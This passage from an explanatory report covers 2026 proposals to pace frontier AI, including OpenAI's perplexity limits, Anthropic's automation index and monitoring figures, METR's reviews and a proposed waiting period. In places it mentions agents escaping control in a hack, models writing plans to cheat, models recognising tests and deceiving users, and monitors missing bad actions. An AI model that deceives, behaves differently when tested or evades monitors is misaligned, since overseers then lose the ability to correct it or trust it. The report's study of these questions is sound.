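Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no legal force. The simplest explanation is that he opposed slowing AI. His government had acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but export controls would have been poorly suited to limiting what an American company trained in its own data centres. Congress could hardly have passed a law in 17 days, even with Trump's support.

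The accord also needed signatures from executives who disagreed with each other. On the day the July letter came out, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Huang had accused AI companies of emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products. Amodei could sign the accord alongside Zuckerberg and Huang only because nothing in it would slow any of them down.

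Supporters of pacing hadn't given the government a specific limit to adopt either. The July signatories had asked for tools that might make a limit possible later. Amodei wanted limits on the rate of progress, but he expected companies and governments to work them out together. Even a sympathetic president would have had to decide what to measure and what rate of progress to allow.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

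Some critics think the companies' warnings serve the companies' own interests. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote about the letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause.

That reply works less well against David Sacks, who told AI companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He thought demanding new rules first would look like blackmail. Amodei's answer is that competition law makes some forms of coordination difficult without government support. Altman disagreed in part, writing that companies didn't need an exemption or a law to begin. If he is right, the companies could have taken joint steps beyond praising the idea of pacing.

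Critics also charge that large companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called their proposals "a cartel by any other name". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race, that its proposals would make rivals adopt practices it already had, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

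Critics also suspect hype. OpenAI's July admission does contain some marketing, since the company described the hack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. But a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to advertise that it lost control of hundreds of agents. Huang and Gomez also have their own interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on and Cohere would have to follow its larger rivals' rules.

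OpenAI paused training and accepted new controls "at the cost of research velocity". On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman also ruled out selling shares that year, calling it "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. This may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appeared, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff the month before that a sale could come as early as 2027.

People with less to gain have supported the warnings. METR and Redwood don't sell AI models, and their researchers confirmed that the hack was worse than the first accounts suggested. Soares, whose institute isn't a frontier developer either, thought the July letter was too mild. Karpf doubts that METR can be a strong check on Anthropic, partly because the AI safety community is small and close-knit.

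Suspicion that the companies were acting in their own interest weakens their proposals more than their account of the hack, which the victim and outside investigators confirmed. In September, the claim that AI research was accelerating still depended largely on the companies' own figures, so readers had more reason to be cautious about it.

Embedded evaluators are one proposal that could serve a company's interests. Karpf expects evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and argues that bank supervisors are effective because banks are legally required to admit them and can be fined. Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. A law that also covered Anthropic would prevent it from sending its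 evaluators away when their findings became inconvenient.

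## OpenAI's perplexity figures and limits tied to them

In September 2026 Amodei asked for limits on how fast AI improves but did not say how to measure the improvement. On 22 November OpenAI published a possible answer, an essay by Jakub Pachocki called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pachocki released the company's internal scores for its models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and proposed that developers agree on limits tied to such scores. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

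### How to calculate perplexity

AI companies build a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, makes it better at tasks like answering questions or writing software. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki considers pretraining more important because he thinks later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created.

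Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

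Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77, which gives a perplexity of 2.15. The model was therefore about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

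Pachocki reports log-perplexities but doesn't name the base of the logarithm in the main text of his essay. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads them as natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. On that reading, the published values convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI reports or expects |
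|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that nobody can name yet |

If the logarithms were in base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 and the later model's would be 1.69. The order of the models would stay the same.

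A rise from 37% to 47% compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model would typically give the actual text a probability about 10 billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would. Few voters could tell this from the published numbers, so the essay is more useful to developers and regulators than to the general public.

### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

OpenAI calculated all these scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of the models' training data. Pachocki chose this dataset because the company relies on it most today. He concedes that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general abilities, given their training data. The code is also private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's help.

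A rival testing its models on different text would get a different score, because some text is easier to predict. Even on the same text, scores depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 900 longer ones, the models score 0.90 (900/1,000) and 1.00 (900/900). That gap is bigger than the one OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

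Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve the tokenizer problem. If the file had 3,000 characters, both models would score 0.30 per character. The companies would still need a shared set of test files, and someone would have to keep them secret, since a model trained on them could predict them from memory. An outside evaluator could hold the files and run each company's models on them, but would need access to models the companies hadn't released.

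Pachocki says one of the weaknesses of his proposal is that companies' scores are hard to compare, but he expects developers to find a way around this if they commit to transparency. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that the scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### The acceleration in 2026

Comparisons between OpenAI's own models avoid some of these problems. Two days after the essay, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI would need about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. But the recent rate is based on only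 nine months of models.

The old rate is a misleading baseline because OpenAI's effort to improve pretraining varied over that period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that, by the research organisation Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 had used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from OpenAI returning to pretraining after concentrating on other methods, so the factor of seven probably overstates how much faster its research has become.

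Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part of it to automation. He also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because pretraining researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He doubts that AI would speed up safety research enough to keep pace.

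The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, which Pachocki partly acknowledges when he says that AI research depends more on experiments. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but a researcher with a new idea for pretraining has to train a model to test it. Davidson's point about a shortage of computing power therefore applies to pretraining research too.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data. A small sample of one company's code might favour models that happened to train on similar code. Developers can also include more code in pretraining, which could lower the loss on a code test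 more than it improves the model overall.

Mowshowitz also suggests that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o in 2024. Its vocabulary is about twice as large, so it usually needs fewer tokens to cover the same text, which raises the average loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate how much the models of 2024 and 2025 improved on GPT-4. The switch couldn't by itself explain the steep fall in 2026, because those models were made long after it.

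### Progress that perplexity misses

The flat stretch in the curve is also the clearest evidence that perplexity doesn't capture all of a model's capabilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which greatly improved their results without lowering their perplexity. The time horizon measured by METR rose from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for GPT-5. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train a model with a perplexity much below GPT-4's, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that progress.

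Perplexity also can't be used to predict which abilities a model will have. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known that mathematical discoveries would begin at 0.76. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The link between perplexity and past abilities is also less certain than the figures suggest. OpenAI probably improved the training that follows pretraining during the same period, so better pretraining scores may explain only part of the gains. Google DeepMind researchers made a related objection, which PYMNTS summarised by saying that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

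Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason to use perplexity. A test for biological weapons can only find a danger that someone thought to test for, whereas developers could use perplexity to tell when a model is likely to have unfamiliar abilities. But he would be asking companies to give up a more capable model because of a danger he can't describe. Officials acted quickly on Mythos Preview when they heard about a specific threat to banks, and they would have much less to act on if they were warned only that something unknown may happen at 0.70.

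Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary file name, so even an ideal model would have a loss above 0. Lowering a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the excess above the minimum if the minimum is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. As models approach the minimum, Pachocki expects progress on the score to look slower while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence. A series of limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence.

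### What readers made of the figures

People who already worried about rapid progress welcomed the essay, and Mowshowitz collected several of their responses. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague of hers at METR, who posts under the name Tenobrus, praised the data but wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Tenobrus still preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company that needs half as much computing power for the same result could stay under a fixed limit while its models kept improving, but its perplexity scores would show the improvement.

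Raschka drew a different conclusion from the same chart. He had argued for a year that pretraining was still making progress, and he was pleased that one of the secretive companies had finally published evidence for it. He expects the big companies to keep investing in pretraining. An investor or rival who thought pretraining was finished could learn from OpenAI's figures that it still yields gains, which would encourage spending rather than restraint.

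These readers are a poor test of whether the figures persuade sceptics, because Kokotajlo and Cotra expected fast progress before the essay appeared and Raschka already believed pretraining was working.

### From a score to a limit

Pachocki wants developers to have shared rules for evaluating models between 0.68 and 0.70 by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. After meeting a concrete monitoring milestone, they could continue to the next limit.

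His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Chain-of-thought monitoring can catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat. Brockman has explained that it may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

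Pachocki doesn't say that 0.70 is the first limit, though that is a natural reading. According to International Business Times, Reuters reported that he also didn't say exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. These omissions may matter more than the missing number. A company eager to resume training might call a new monitoring tool a successor whether it caught 60% or 99% of a model's attempts to deceive its users. Developers could agree on a test in advance, for instance by training models to misbehave in known ways and requiring the tool to catch nearly all of them. But a model that recognised the test might behave differently in ordinary use.

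Perplexity has one advantage as a trigger, which is that a company could stop training before it reached a limit. Developers can watch the loss fall during pretraining and can usually forecast it from smaller training runs. Tests for dangerous abilities work better on a finished model, when the company has already paid for and built the dangerous system.

A limit would also reverse companies' incentives. Developers now want the lowest score they can get, but under a limit they would want their scores to look high so that they could keep training. A developer could test its models on less predictable text or choose a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens. In the earlier example, the company that divided the file into 900 tokens would appear further from a limit of 0.70, though its model was just as good as the other one. Verifiers would have to control the test text and the method of calculation,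 and they would need other measurements to catch progress made after pretraining.

### The statement of 30 November

Eight days after the essay, Altman and Brockman made Pachocki's proposal a company position in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the post's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

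They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

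Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot. The post also says that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, so it matters more whose judgement counts.

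Perplexity also fits the first principle poorly. It can show that one model predicts code better than another, but it doesn't measure how much smarter either model is than people. To turn "not too far beyond human understanding" into a score, developers would need a measure that compares models with people.

OpenAI had suggested a collective limit long before it published its scores. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation. It also recommended an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems. The 2026 proposals add a way to measure progress and a condition for resuming it, but give less detail about who would enforce a limit.

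OpenAI both published the scores and issued the 30 November statement, so the statement can't count as a response to the disclosure. OpenAI said it had decided to share the scores as a step towards common standards. It is more likely that OpenAI disclosed them because it wanted an agreement than that the disclosure led it to want one.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had worked out a more detailed plan in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe five steps, which line up fairly well with OpenAI's proposals:

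| Step | Coordinated pausing | OpenAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities | Track perplexity and other measurements |
| 2. One developer pauses | It stops work on a model that fails, and on similar models | It stops at the agreed limit |
| 3. Others pause | They learn of the failure and stop similar work | Each stops when it reaches the same limit |
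| 4. Use the time | Analyse the danger and add safeguards | Improve monitoring |
| 5. Resume | Continue once safety thresholds are met | Continue to the next limit after reaching a milestone |

In the measuring step, Alaga and Schuett look for abilities that people already consider dangerous, such as finding software flaws or developing biological weapons. Testing for these abilities gives companies a concrete reason to stop when a model fails, and it avoids stopping models that score well on perplexity but pose no unusual danger. A perplexity limit, however, could catch dangers that nobody has a test for. An agreement could use both, requiring extra tests when a model reaches the perplexity limit and a pause if it fails a test.

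The 2023 plan is more specific about what a developer has to pause. The developer would have to stop training the model that failed, delay any planned training runs, hold back similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. OpenAI doesn't say in its proposals whether a company that had reached the limit could continue reinforcement learning on its existing models. If it could, those models might keep getting more capable throughout the pause.

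The biggest difference is in the third step. Under coordinated pausing, one company's discovery stops similar work everywhere, so rivals can't use the pause to catch up. The leader also stops first under a fixed perplexity limit, but the others continue until they reach the same score. Suppose the limit is 0.70, the leader has reached it, and a rival measured on the same scale is at 0.76. If the rival improves at OpenAI's recent rate, it will reach 0.70 in about five months.

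A perplexity limit would therefore constrain the leading company most and should appeal to companies that are behind. OpenAI may be giving up an advantage by proposing one, or it may be behind in pretraining and hoping the limit would hold back a competitor. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no comparable figures from other companies.

Alaga and Schuett also compare four ways of organising the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with each other to pause. A single auditor could test several companies' models under contracts that required all of them to stop if any model failed. A law could require both the tests and the pause. OpenAI's proposals come closest to an agreement among companies. For monitoring, Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, or an outside body that could read documents, interview employees and attend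 meetings. Companies that signed binding contracts could also be sued for breaking them.

In the 2023 plan, Alaga and Schuett don't suggest a threshold for failing a test, though they call the definition of a failed test one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous abilities. That is easy to agree on when everyone can interpret "sufficiently dangerous" in their own way. Three years later, Altman and Brockman also left the threshold for others to set.

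### Competition law

An agreement to pause could be illegal under antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett single out as an obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival AI companies promised each other to hold back better products, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting supply. Good intentions may not protect them. In a 1978 case about engineers who had agreed not to bid against each other on price, the Supreme Court rejected their argument that competition would lead to unsafe work.

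Companies have more freedom to agree on technical and safety standards, because courts often weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing on how to calculate perplexity would therefore probably carry less legal risk than agreeing not to train a model below 0.70. A shared method would make scores comparable, but it would not slow development as the limit would.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns. An auditor with a separate contract with each developer would notify all of them when a model failed its tests, so the companies wouldn't have to contact each other. A court could still infer an agreement among the companies if each signed only because it knew the others would.

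A law requiring every developer to pause would be legally safer, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal with competitors. Congress could also exempt a specific safety agreement from antitrust law. Altman thought companies could begin without an exemption. He may be right about sharing measurements and safety methods, but a joint limit on training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

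### Whether rivals have followed

No other developer had published comparable scores when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* covered the essay. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the proposal. On 30 November, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to release their figures. Rivals had had only eight days to respond by then, so they may still have been considering the proposal.

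He suggests that they start with scores for their own successive models, even if nobody can compare the scores across companies yet. These would show whether pretraining sped up elsewhere at about the same time as at OpenAI. That would help settle Ord's doubt, since a quirk in OpenAI's test data couldn't produce the same bend in another company's curve.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode suspects that METR's November assessment of Anthropic contained similar scores before the company redacted it. He says he is guessing and has no private information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly but hasn't proposed a specific alternative measure.

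Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that Amodei called for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's statement. Anthropic can still start pretraining when it chooses and wouldn't have to stop at any particular score, so the delay doesn't mean it has accepted OpenAI's limit.

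Altman sees a possible forum for an agreement in the voluntary White House accord.

OpenAI could commit to a limit without waiting for its rivals. If it wrote a specific perplexity score into the safety framework that California requires, the state could seek a fine for violating that limit, though OpenAI could avoid the fine by changing the framework first.

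## Anthropic's automation figures and its proposed speed limits

While OpenAI proposed limits based on how well its models predict text, Anthropic has concentrated on how much of the work of building new models its AI already does. It published figures on this in June and September 2026. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

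### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, starts with public tests. In one, CORE-Bench, AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research using the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. But public tests can't show whether AI is speeding up a company's research, so Anthropic also released internal figures. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024.

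Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In July METR (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. One of its models was the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for work that combines several inputs. Applied to Anthropic's figure, it gives

increase in a researcher's output = 8^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, their output has risen 2.8-fold. If they spent a quarter, it has risen 1.7-fold. METR reported that every model it tried put the increase above two.

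The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that researchers can partly replace one kind of work with another, for instance by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. If they can't, the gain is smaller. For example, if coding took half of a project's time and now takes none, but everything else takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

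In September the company introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, the research organisation, running from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. Epoch AI has rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 in this way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's results for August:

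| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, including finding the problem, with no person involved | None |

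Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI R&D work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. It used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate work done by models like itself, or treat an employee's enthusiastic message as proof that Claude had done most of the work. A constant bias couldn't explain the rise, but a change in how staff write about Claude might explain some of it. Campbell (2026) says in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other companies could produce the same index and have third parties validate it. Validators would need to read a sample of the underlying messages, which no company would want to publish.

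Anthropic also reported how it supervises its AI agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Without knowing how many bad actions the monitors miss, it is hard to tell whether a low blocking rate reflects well-behaved agents or a weak monitor.

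The third set of figures covered computing power. In one week of July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out.

OpenAI describes automation by the kind of job its AI can do. On 6 September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

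The two companies' claims can't be ranked because Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's work Claude leads, while an AI could qualify as OpenAI's intern even if OpenAI rarely used it. In a September paper on a possible intelligence explosion, OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called on developers to disclose more.

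### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without making the company much faster. Suppose that Claude does the tasks it leads ten times as fast as people would and those it collaborates on one and a half times as fast, with no effect on the rest. Work that used to take 100 days would now take

26/10 + 64/1.5 + 10 = 55 days

and would go 1.8 times as fast. If collaborating with Claude saved no time at all, the same work would take 77 days, a speed-up of only 1.3.

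In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It had also written a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly have passed two. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

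The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was well short of a doubling. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference became public because METR had access to both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a disagreement about whether a model has crossed it matters even when the present risk is low.

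In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Changing the details of the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than competitors' models.

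There are other reasons for caution, some of which Infobae lists. The benchmarks test work that is easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. One year is also a short time to establish a lasting change. Anthropic can therefore reasonably deny that it has shown a sustained doubling, even if METR is also reasonable in saying that its pace has roughly doubled.

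Outsiders can't settle the question by testing released products. Some of the evidence comes from models Anthropic had finished but not released, and including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. This is a strong argument for pace disclosure, since the public may otherwise learn about an acceleration only after the company releases the resulting models.

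Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report but accepted that they made its work harder to check. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". It instead outlined five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at the frontier. The fullest summary of these principles, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, includes few details about publication, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from what each principle would require.

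| Principle | What developers would have to do | Who would probably get the information |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train or internally use a new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Regulators and auditors; the public if the law requires publication |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Testers and regulators; the public might hear only the verdict |
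| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts access similar to an employee's | The evaluators, who could publish conclusions but probably not all their evidence |
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones | Anyone allowed to inspect internal usage records |
| Capability thresholds | Improve safety enough before training or deploying a model above a threshold | An agency would have the scores; it could publish the thresholds |

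The risk assessments would give regulators earlier warning than the American state laws do, because a developer would have to look for dangers before it finished the model. An assessment written at the start of training would be partly a forecast, though, because the developer couldn't yet test the finished model. Zvi supports independent audits of these reports but doubts that legislators could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

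The tests would cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. In June, Amodei had proposed only that regulators be able to block releases. His November proposal would also let them block training and internal use, so it could limit development.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Anthropic has said that its evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. They could therefore check whether Claude's ratings of its own work were fair. Zvi thinks companies haven't fully kept their promise to give evaluators employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

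METR's November assessment was separate from the embedded programme, but it gives an idea of what the public might learn from such a programme. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material.

For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. He would leave the numbers to a qualified government agency and has proposed none himself. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

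Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. People harmed by a company's carelessness could still sue, even if the model it released had passed every required test.

### How much a waiting period slows a developer

The waiting period, the most specific of the five principles, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei doesn't think current models can do this but believes they may be able to soon. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

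A wait of 60 days doesn't necessarily delay the next model by 60 days, because the developer can keep working with its older models. Suppose that research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, the developer completes work that would have taken only w/g days with the new model's help. The time it loses is

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

A developer that trains a new frontier model every four months, for example, might finish one on 1 January and would normally finish the next on 1 May. With a 60-day wait, it can't use the January model for capability research until 2 March. If the January model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor did, the next model is ready on 13 May, 12 days late. If the January model doubles the speed of research, the next model is ready on 31 May. If people and older models can make no progress without the January model,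 the next model is ready on 30 June.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| No progress without it | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The same rule therefore slows a developer more as new models become more useful to its research. If AI could build its own successor in ten days, and only the newest model could do it, a developer could produce 36 models in a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to five. But if each model speeds up research by only a quarter, the developer would still produce almost three models a year under a 60-day wait.

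The delays in the table are probably too long for current developers. The formula assumes that the new model would speed up everything left to do, but some of the time between models goes into a training run whose length depends mainly on computing power. A developer may also have started training the next model before finishing the current one. In that case, the wait would mostly affect the model after next.

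Safety work would be exempt from the wait and could begin as soon as the company approved the new model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. This is sensible, since a better model may help find flaws in itself. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, so someone would have to decide which projects count as safety work. The wait would apply only to a "much more capable" model, so a developer might train several slightly better models instead. Legislators could prevent this by measuring the total improvement since the last wait. They would also need to decide whether a rival's researchers could use the new model if the developer sold it during the waiting period.

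The wait would also allow time to study the new model. METR had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, about the length of a 14-day wait. It needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require, and the company may lengthen it over time. He presented this and the company's other measures as experiments, so Anthropic hasn't promised to keep them.

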